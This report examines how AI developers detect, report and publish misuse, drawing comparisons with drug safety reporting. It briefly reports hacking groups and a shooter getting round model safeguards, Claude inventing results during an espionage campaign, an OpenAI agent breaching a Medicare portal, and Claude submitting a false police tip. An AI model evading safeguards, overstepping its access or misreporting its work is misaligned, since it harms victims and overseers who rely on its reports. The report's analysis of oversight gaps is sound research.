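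Some misuse gets past the classifiers. They screen a huge number of requests, and much of what a criminal asks for looks like ordinary programming, translation or marketing. A developer can make the classifiers stricter, but then they flag more innocent customers and investigators have more false alarms to read.

People whose accounts are banned can return with new ones. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that OpenAI recognised when it came back to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. If a developer fails to connect a new account with an old one, it may count one operation as two or miss the second attempt.

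The work may also be spread over several companies' models, so that each developer's part may look harmless on its own. The returning Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it apparently meant to make with other models. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the operators in OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models. Kashif's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (2026) reports on an amateur who used two developers' agents in the same campaign.

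Downloaded models, which leave no central logs, are a bigger gap. At least seven Chinese developers release capable models for anyone to download, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a paper on the security risks of Chinese AI. These companies' own logs would not show misuse on other people's computers.

Even a developer that hosts its own model may not keep every request. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers contracts under which they do not store the customer's requests. Automated filters can still check each request as it arrives, but investigators who later learn of a new kind of attack cannot search these customers' past requests for it.

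Even when logs exist, a search can miss incidents. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on AI systems that break rules on their own, notes that Anthropic's first scan for a certain type of incident missed one of the four it eventually found. Those incidents involved models misbehaving, so they are weak evidence of how often Anthropic misses criminals. Criminals are probably harder to find, though, because they have reason to disguise what they do.

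### Misuse that outsiders found first

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four hacking groups that had used AI models in attacks between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises WIRED's article on the findings. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They broke into health care organisations in Argentina and attacked government targets in Brazil and Colombia. All four groups got around the models' safeguards, and nobody had publicly reported any of the groups before.

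Anthropic's September report covers the same months, but an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic missed the groups or noticed them, banned the accounts and left the cases out, because Anthropic publishes only a selection of cases. CrowdStrike found the groups because all four had left their own servers open to anyone on the internet. It could not have found them by watching Claude, and more careful groups would not have left their servers open.

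One of OpenAI's published cases also began with an outside tip, this one from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and for impersonating the police. OpenAI might have found the network later without the tip.

The public sometimes notices misuse before the developer acts. After an update in late December 2025, people used xAI's model, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and minors. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an outside estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted its image tools in response to the uproar. Misuse on this scale is hard to overlook, particularly when the images appear on a public social network, but fraud and hacking rarely leave such visible evidence of which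 model was used.

These cases show that developers are not always the first to find or publish misuse, but they are too incomplete to establish how often this happens, because every list leaves out misuse that no one has found.

### Estimating the unseen share

No published study appears to estimate what share of AI misuse goes unreported. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed what 13 organisations disclose. It found that providers report child sexual abuse material, but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

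Related research does not give a rate either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies tell American investors. Unlike the drug method, it tests whether a company disclosed that type of risk, not whether it reported the incident, and it leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a method from disease surveillance to correct for incidents that reach a public database late, but the method cannot account for incidents that never reach it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which searches social media for cases of AI systems deceiving their users, concludes that nobody can estimate the unreported share without developers' internal monitoring data. Estimating the unreported share of misuse probably requires that data too.

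With access to those data, researchers could borrow a method from ecology called capture-recapture, which estimates the size of a population from two incomplete lists. Suppose a developer finds 80 criminal operations on its model in a year. Security companies and the police, working separately, find 50 operations that used the same model. Ten are on both lists.

The outsiders' list acts as a test of the developer. Of the 50 operations that the outsiders found, the developer had found 10, or 20 per cent. If it finds 20 per cent of all operations, then its 80 cases are 20 per cent of the total:

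Estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 10 = 400

The two lists together contain 120 different operations, so about 280 of the 400 would be unknown to everyone except the people running them. By the drug formula, the developer has missed 1 − 80/400, or 80 per cent. If it publishes only 20 of its 80 cases, 95 per cent of all the operations are missing from its public reports. Better detection would lower the first rate, but the gap between the two rates comes from the developer's decisions about what to publish.

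Rolland and colleagues used this method for the kidney injuries in Angers. They found 460 cases in the hospital's coded records and 67 in the national reporting database, with 59 in both. The calculation above gives an estimated total of 522 cases, or 521 with a standard correction for small samples. About 53 patients were therefore on neither list. A second French study, *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method* (2022), found that only 6.1 per cent of such injuries were in the same database.

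The method works only if the lists are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. In AI security the lists are not independent, because the two sides exchange tips. OpenAI acted on a tip from WhatsApp, and Anthropic names intelligence partners among its sources.

Tips make the estimate too low. Suppose the outsiders in the example tell the developer about 20 of the 40 operations it had missed. The developer's list grows to 100 and the overlap to 30, so the formula gives 100 × 50 ÷ 30, or about 167, although the true number of operations hasn't changed. If they pass on all 40, the formula gives 120, as though no unknown operations existed. Companies should keep sharing tips, but each would have to record where every case came from, so that researchers could compare only the cases that each side found by itself. Even that comparison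 might leave out an operation that the developer would have caught a week after the tip.

Careless criminals distort the result in the same direction. A group that leaves its servers open is easier for outsiders to find and may also be easier for the developer to find, so such groups tend to appear on both lists, which then overlap too much. Researchers would have the same problem if they used published threat reports instead of the developer's full list, because a developer picks notable cases to publish and outsiders are likely to have noticed those too.

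Other errors push the estimate up. Researchers have to match cases across the two lists, and outsiders often cannot identify the model involved. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents logged in the AI Incident Database since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Each match researchers miss lowers the overlap they count and raises the estimated total.

Ten shared cases is also a small number, so the estimate is imprecise. With the correction that Rolland and colleagues used, the example gives a total of about 375, with a 95 per cent margin from roughly 200 to 550. That would still be enough to distinguish a developer that catches most operations from one that catches a few. But it would cover only models that the developer hosts, because there is no developer's list to compare for downloaded models.

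### Developers that publish nothing

Many developers publish no misuse cases. AI Imperative 2030's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) looked at 30 companies and found that 60 per cent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products or users. The group campaigns for the United States to win the AI race, so it has a stake in that comparison.

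A broader assessment also finds a few companies well ahead. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on information sharing. Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B-. Meta got a D+, while xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) got a D or D-. These grades are a rough guide to which companies publish misuse reports, because incident reporting is only one of the ten indicators used. Since xAI is American and Mistral is French, the divide is not simply between America and China.

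General transparency scores are an even rougher guide. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, perhaps partly because the researchers had changed the indicators. IBM scored highest, at 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish regular threat reports, yet they were in a middle group that averaged 36, so a company can evidently be open about misuse while keeping much else secret. The areas where companies disclosed least included what happens after release, such as how people use the models.

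This uneven publishing makes comparisons between developers misleading. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes and cannot be used to estimate how common incidents are or how risky a vendor is. Criminals may well prefer ChatGPT and Claude, as a count of published cases by company would probably suggest, but such a count cannot establish this because a developer that never searched for misuse would have no cases to include.

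A company that publishes nothing may still report to its government. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require providers of generative AI to stop illegal content or misuse when they detect it and to inform the authorities promptly, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). On paper this duty is much broader than California's, because it has no threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars. DeepSeek may therefore have told Chinese officials about misuse that is unknown abroad. But illegal content in China includes much political speech, so even a full count of these reports would not be comparable with an American developer's list of fraud and hacking cases.

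## What happens between noticing a case and reporting it

Companies sometimes report known harms late or not at all. Researchers have measured how often drug manufacturers miss their reporting deadlines, but nobody can do the same for AI developers, because most misuse has no reporting deadline and no public record shows when a developer first noticed a case. The best-documented example of late reporting by an AI developer comes from Canada, where OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user in June 2025 and told the police about her only after she had killed eight people in February 2026.

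### How late drug manufacturers are

Paul Ma, Iván Marinovic and Pinar Karaca-Mandic published the main study of these delays in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015. They examined more than 1.6 million expedited reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA between January 2004 and June 2014, and counted the days from when the company heard of a case to when the FDA received the report. Companies missed the 15-day limit for 160,383 reports, or 9.94 per cent.

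Many of these reports were very late. Psychiatric News' *1 in 10 Serious or Unexpected Adverse Drug Events Not Reported* (2015) states that 5.2 per cent of all the reports took 16 to 90 days, 2.2 per cent took 91 to 180 days, and 2.5 per cent took longer. Almost half of the late reports therefore took more than three months, and about 40,000 took more than six months.

Companies were even slower when the patient had died, sending 13 per cent of death reports late, compared with roughly 9 per cent of other reports. They took more than 90 days to send almost 6 per cent of death reports and 4 per cent of the others, according to Andrews (2015) in *Are Big Drug Companies Too Slow to Report Patient Deaths*. Marinovic told Andrews that companies ought to send death reports fastest.

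There may be an innocent explanation, since a company might want to check a death more carefully than a rash. Karaca-Mandic herself told the Minnesota Daily that an investigation can take longer than 15 days, and a Tufts University researcher quoted by BioPharma Dive argued that companies shouldn't put speed ahead of accuracy.

The researchers replied that the regulation doesn't give companies this discretion, since the 15-day limit applies even while a company is still investigating. They saw no plausible practical reason for delays of several months. Checking could explain many of the reports that arrived in the third or fourth week, but hardly the 40,000 that took more than half a year. Companies may have lost some of those within a large organisation rather than deliberately held them back, and the researchers could not tell neglect from concealment.

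The study also could not detect reports that companies never sent, because the researchers had only the reports that manufacturers had submitted and the dates they supplied. A company can avoid the deadline by classing a serious event as minor or recording a later date of receipt, and the FDA has sent companies warning letters about both. The researchers therefore thought that 10 per cent was an underestimate.

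Criminal cases show that some companies have withheld safety information, but not how often this happens. Three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions to four drugs, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*. The same paper describes a manufacturer that did not disclose a safety database to an FDA advisory committee reviewing its drug aprotinin. GlaxoSmithKline's $3 billion settlement in 2012 also covered charges that it had withheld safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia.

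No later study seems to have repeated the measurement, so the 10 per cent figure describes companies as they were more than a decade ago. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* measures the whole period from the start of a patient's reaction to the FDA receiving a report, for three drugs with side effects that were not yet known. For the antibiotic telithromycin, the median was 328 days before the FDA issued a warning and 16 days afterwards. For the other two drugs, it fell from 173 days to 57 and from 238 to 87. Much of the delay probably came before the manufacturer heard of the case, because a doctor has to suspect the drug first. Even a manufacturer that always meets its deadline may therefore report a reaction nearly a year after it began.

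### The Tumbler Ridge account

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

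On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old user shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge (CP24 (2026)) before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required before it would go to the police (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

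The letter describes a looser threshold. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today.

OpenAI had started revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, and so before the attack. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts that the company had already banned under the old criteria. If there was none, a user whom OpenAI would now report could have stayed unreported because she had come to its attention too early. In drug reporting, a case that does not qualify for an expedited report normally still goes to the regulator in the next periodic batch, whereas OpenAI could only tell the police or keep the case to itself.

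The consequences for OpenAI continued through the year:

- In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest that will include the role of AI (JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)).
- In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reported.
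- In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco for failing to notify the police. Dozens of claims by victims and families were already before the California courts, and OpenAI had asked for their dismissal on the grounds that they belonged in British Columbia.
- In October, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It promised a public report on violence prevention every six months, starting in early 2027.

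The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). No court has tested the allegation, but it fits the earlier press reports. It is also compatible with O'Leary's account, since managers could have overruled their staff because they thought the messages fell short of the threshold.

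The best evidence on whether they judged correctly would be the messages, which British Columbia asked for and OpenAI refused to provide. A few days after the province sued, an American journalist published some of the conversations and reported that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). In November, another media report alleged that the chatbot had advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

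Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The province argues in its lawsuit that it could have. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) reports that the local police already knew the shooter was unstable, because they had gone to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. A warning from OpenAI might have made them take her more seriously, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

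### Why a developer might set a high threshold

OpenAI's products have hundreds of millions of users, and very few of them are planning to kill someone. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A very good screening tool might flag 90 of the 100 and wrongly flag only one in 10,000 of the other users. It would still flag about 10,000 people who aren't planning an attack, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct. The people wrongly flagged might be novelists, frightened teenagers or people with violent thoughts that they will never act on.

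Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable" (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)). *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, objects that the police would have to gather the context of each conversation to find the real threats. It also argues that some people who use chatbots to work through difficult emotions in private would stop if they thought a conversation could bring the police to their door. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an advocacy group's opinion piece in the Epoch Times, raises the constitutional concern that such reports could give the police private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read.

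A mistaken report can seriously harm the person it names. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a farmer in Brazil. OpenAI linked to a news report about him when it announced its 200 referrals. For about two months, the man allegedly told ChatGPT how he meant to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the boy's life, or it may have led to a man being jailed over something he would never have done.

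These are good arguments against sending the police automated flags that no one has reviewed. They are weaker against reporting a case like Tumbler Ridge, which human reviewers had already examined and some wanted to report to the police. A developer could report only the cases its trained reviewers recommend, which would be far fewer than 10,000. Some of those reports would still be wrong, but the police could compare them with what they already knew about the person, which OpenAI could not do.

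In March, Geist (2026) opposed lowering the standard for reporting to the police. He wanted companies to publish their standards and yearly totals of what they disclose to the authorities, so that the government could step in if the standards were too strict. CIGI's article mentions another compromise, in which developers would report worrying cases to an independent commission instead of the police. That would be closer to drug reporting, where the regulator receives many doubtful cases and reports do not lead to arrests.

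OpenAI's own figures show how much difference the rules make. The law requires it to report each apparent offence involving child sexual abuse images, but OpenAI decides for itself which threats to pass on to law enforcement. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Per quarter, that is roughly 300 times its number of referrals to law enforcement. The ratio doesn't show that OpenAI reports too few threats, because illegal images are easier to recognise than a plan to kill and may be more common.

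### Slow warnings about the developers' own agents

Two incidents in 2026 give some further evidence of how fast developers tell the people affected. In both, models misbehaved without anyone misusing them, so the incidents are relevant here only to the speed of reporting.

In June, OpenAI's models gained access to systems at four Australian government agencies. One agent breached a data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised, named the agencies and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

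In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

These delays may include time before the companies noticed what their models had done, as well as time taken to report it. But neither company had to weigh a suspected criminal's privacy against a prompt warning, as OpenAI had to in the Tumbler Ridge case. If developers take months to tell a government about their own agents' mistakes, outsiders shouldn't assume that they report misuse cases within days.

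### How developers choose cases to publish

A developer's decision to publish a case is separate from its decision to tell the authorities. Anthropic picked the cases in its September 2026 report for being notable and novel rather than typical. It hopes they will help other developers spot similar patterns and show governments how new threats develop.

Novelty is a sensible criterion for those purposes, since a security team learns little from its fiftieth account of a routine romance scam. Drug regulators also give priority to unexpected reactions, but the familiar ones still reach the FDA in periodic reports. AI developers have no equivalent to those periodic reports, so a kind of misuse can drop out of their threat reports just because it has become common.

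Developers also don't always choose the cases that did the most harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a network that promoted a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people, but OpenAI says its "elaborate construction" set it apart.

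Cases chosen this way can show that something has happened, but not how often. Anthropic writes that attackers of every type it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now run largely autonomous attacks. That could be true whether such attacks make up half of all the hacking attempted with Claude or 0.1 per cent.

A developer may also have good reasons to leave out an important case. The police might still be investigating, a victim might not want to be identified, or others might use the details to repeat the attack. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer omitted a case for one of these reasons or to avoid embarrassment.

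### Reasons to hide a case and reasons to dramatise it

A drug manufacturer has a motive to keep quiet about harm, since bad news can reduce sales and lead to lawsuits. Andrews gives an example of how a company may disclose less where it has more choice. The maker of Acthar, a costly drug for a rare syndrome in children, sent the FDA reports of 20 deaths among children treated in 2013, but did not mention the deaths as a risk in its financial reports to investors. The reports to the FDA did not establish that the drug had caused the deaths.

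AI developers have similar motives, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may have strengthened them. British Columbia's case depends on the fact that OpenAI noticed the account and its employees discussed it. A developer with no reviewers would have had no internal warning to ignore, so a company's lawyers might reasonably conclude that it is safer to look less closely or write less down. Drug law counters this temptation by requiring manufacturers to keep their records and letting them deny that a report is an admission of fault. AI developers have no such duty or protection for most misuse.

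AI developers also have a motive for reporting misuse that drug companies lack for reporting side effects. An account of a dangerous operation can make a model look powerful and its developer look vigilant. Anthropic's statement that AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing data from some 200 organisations is a warning, but it also shows how capable Claude is. Some security researchers have disputed how much of the work the AI did in the attack that Anthropic reported in November 2025.

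Anthropic also reports that it found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and notes that they have safeguards against such use. The safeguards may well be the reason, but attackers may also have had less access to those models or hidden their activity better. Of these explanations, Anthropic offers the one that favours its newest products.

OpenAI's October announcement had a similar slant. The company wrote that its referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and supported this with links to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer. It did not say how many of the 200 referrals had led to arrests or charges, or how many were mistaken.

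These opposing motives make bias harder to correct for in threat reports than in drug reports. Readers of the drug record can assume that manufacturers' delays and omissions mostly make the harm look smaller. In a threat report, a developer may exaggerate how much its model contributed to one attack and leave out a worse one.

Developers' threat reports are most likely to omit cases where the developer noticed something and made the wrong decision. The reports describe operations that the developer found and stopped, and Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case its September report covers. OpenAI could have counted the June 2025 account as a success at the time, since its system had flagged a dangerous user and the company had banned her. The public learned of the argument among OpenAI's staff from the Wall Street Journal.

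## What a published case lets an outsider check

Readers of a case published by a developer have to decide whether to believe it. Drug regulators have the same problem with every report they receive, and they have largely agreed on the facts they need. AI developers have no such agreement, so how much an outsider can check varies from case to case, sometimes within the same threat report.

### The facts a drug report needs

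In the earlier example, a woman developed a rash a week after starting a new medicine. Anyone judging whether the drug caused it needs to know both dates, because a rash that came first can't be a side effect. The dose matters because a reaction to ten times the usual amount may never occur in normal use. Her age, illness and other medicines could suggest another cause. It also helps to know the outcome, including whether the rash faded when she stopped the drug and returned when she started again.

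The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization, has built a completeness score called vigiGrade from facts like these. A complete report scores 1. A report loses half its score if it doesn't give the time between taking the drug and the reaction. A missing age, sex, outcome or reason for treatment each multiplies the score by 0.7, and lesser gaps multiply it by 0.9. A report that gives neither the timing nor the patient's age therefore scores at most:

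1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

Only reports that score above 0.8 count as well documented, so any one of those five gaps is enough to fail a report.

Outsiders can't calculate the full score from the public databases because these leave out the timing. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) instead counted how often the fields that Canada and Britain publish were filled in. Both countries publish the patient's age and sex, the outcome, and how the patient took the drug. Canada also publishes the dose and the reason for treatment. The study covered 17,897 reports from 2014 to 2023 on three classes of diabetes drugs, including Ozempic's class.

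| Who sent the report to the regulator | Canada: average completeness | Canada: every field filled in | UK: average completeness | UK: every field filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and other consumers | 82% | 53% | 80% | 38% |
| Health professionals | 82% | 49% | 82% | 47% |
| Drug companies | 57% | 15% | 69% | 21% |

In Canada, 49 per cent of company reports gave the dose, compared with more than three-quarters of the reports that patients and professionals sent directly. The gap in Britain looks smaller partly because every British report recorded an outcome. Without that field, average completeness there would be about 59 per cent for company reports and about 76 per cent for health professionals' reports.

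Dedefo and colleagues write that details missing from company reports may have been lost or omitted at the company, or may never have been provided by the original reporter. For example, a patient who phones a company to complain about nausea may not mention her dose, and the company has to report the case anyway. A doctor who chooses to fill in the regulator's form probably has her notes open. Their data can't separate these explanations because they compared different cases, which reached the regulator by different routes. To separate them, someone would have to compare a company's notes of its phone calls with the reports it filed.

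Reports about these drugs are often incomplete, whoever sends them. A companion study by Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues (2025), *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases*, examined 290,079 reports from Canada, the United States, Britain and Denmark. Every available field was filled in for 30 per cent of reports in Canada and the United States, 40 per cent in Britain and 51 per cent in Denmark. These figures don't rank the countries fairly, because each publishes a different set of fields. In the American database, about half the reports lacked the patient's age and half lacked the date of the event. Serious American cases were better documented, with 68 per cent including an age, compared with 38 per cent of the others.

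Drug reports set a modest standard. Their main advantage is that researchers can see and count the fields left blank. A threat report is written in prose, so a reader may not notice that it omits the date an attack began.

### The dispute over Anthropic's espionage case

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most disputed of the published cases. Anthropic wrote that in mid-September 2025 it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A "handful" of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

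Several fields that an assessor would look for in a drug report are missing or vague here. Anthropic gives the month of detection and says it spent ten days mapping the operation, but not when the attacks began. It doesn't name the victims or give their exact number. The closest equivalent to a dose is the estimate of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic based this on the operation's pace, request volume and activity patterns, but published no calculation.

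The estimate also depends on what counts as work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the system. Once the framework was running, Claude sent its findings to a person for review before going further. Klein thought the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. Counting the work of building the framework would lower Claude's share, but only Anthropic has the data to work out by how much.

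Security researchers complained mostly that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces of an attack that others can look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher based in Britain, wrote that it held nothing defenders could act on, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. The Stack quoted a specialist known as djnn, who listed what such a report normally provides: web domains, file fingerprints, the addresses the attackers used, and the names of their tools. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that did include indicators, which the security company Volexity had published a month earlier about another group that used AI.

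University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that an organisation attacked with the same tools, from the same computers, could have used the omitted indicators to work out that it was a victim of the same campaign.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop. There can be good reasons to withhold indicators from the public, since attackers also read threat reports and can move to new servers. Private sharing may have protected many organisations, but it doesn't help readers check whether the account is true unless a recipient says publicly what it found.

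The report also gives no grounds for blaming the Chinese state. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets fitted the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose developer was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Anthropic's September 2026 report calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the original wording but may not reflect a change of view.

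Because outsiders could check so little, some of the argument turned to Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open models out of existence. But the report also states that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. This admission counts in Anthropic's favour, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model would probably have left it out.

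Indicators alone would not have settled the dispute, because they could show that an attack took place and perhaps who was behind it, but a server address doesn't show whether a person or an AI model typed the commands. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case and asked for evidence that would help answer this question: prompts, code samples, and details of where the model failed and how often people had to step in.

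More than a year later, no victim, government or security company appears to have published its own evidence confirming the campaign. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks that security teams use widely, follows Anthropic's account and cites the same single source for every technique it lists, so it isn't independent confirmation. Retellings have also made the number of victims less clear. Anthropic wrote that the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. MITRE lists data theft among the operations carried out "at approximately 30 entities", and the CyberScoop article opens by saying that the hackers breached at least 30. Without a list of victims, or even an exact number, readers can check these versions only against Anthropic's wording.

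The general claim that hackers can hand most of an attack to an AI model has become much easier to believe since then. CrowdStrike, without Anthropic's help, found four groups using Claude and other models in attacks in 2026. That makes the GTG-1002 account more plausible, but it isn't evidence about what happened to those 30 organisations in September 2025.

### What Anthropic's 2026 report lets others check

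Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check, though some parts are easier than others. In the hotel WiFi case, Anthropic names the attackers' malware and provides indicators of compromise. It also refers to public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group Western governments connect with Russian intelligence.

Microsoft's separate account of the technique corroborates Anthropic's, because Microsoft can see attacks on its customers without Anthropic's logs. But Microsoft published first, so Anthropic's investigators could have read its account before they finished their own. That makes the match weaker evidence than it would be if neither side had seen the other's account.

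For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic lists server addresses, the places where the affiliates stored stolen data, and the identifiers of their Telegram groups. A company that fears it was a victim can search its logs for the server addresses. Finding one would be good evidence that the attackers reached its systems, but the company would still have to take Anthropic's word that AI agents did nearly all the work.

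Another espionage case in the same report is about as hard to check as GTG-1002. Chinese-speaking operators, probably living in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and used Claude to search for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic gives personal details about the operators, including that two were undergraduates and one had been an intern at a named security company. But it lists no indicators and doesn't name the main product or the victims. It may have withheld the product's name because the flaws were still unrepaired, which would be sensible, but it doesn't explain.

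Influence operations are the easiest to check because their output has to be public to have any effect. In one case, Claude helped produce pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The research group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that started its investigation, and separately confirmed who was involved. In another case, Anthropic reproduces a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa that matches text from Claude word for word, and provides an archived copy.

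According to Anthropic, a French advertising company ran a third operation, a network of about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic publishes a sample of the sites and offers the full list separately. It reports that on September 11, 2025, the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anyone with archived copies of the pages could test that claim without Claude's logs.

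Anthropic also flags some of the claims it can't support. For example, the operators of a network of fake accounts in Malaysia had a dashboard that showed millions of views for one official's account. Anthropic warns that it can't verify these figures, which came from the operators' own tools.

### One OpenAI case, claim by claim

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a case that separates public from private evidence fairly well. OpenAI banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. In an operation OpenAI called Fish Food, the users generated posts for Rybar's own channels, as well as comments that appeared on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar.

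| OpenAI's claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Six X accounts posted six of the seven texts that ChatGPT had produced from a single prompt | The posts, their wording and their dates, unless someone has deleted them. Only OpenAI can show that ChatGPT wrote them, or that one prompt produced them all |
| One of the six posts had more than 150,000 views and another had 57 | The view counts on X, and the accounts' follower numbers, which OpenAI gives as over 600,000 and 827 |
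| Other generated texts appeared on Rybar's own channels | The posts on its public channels and website |
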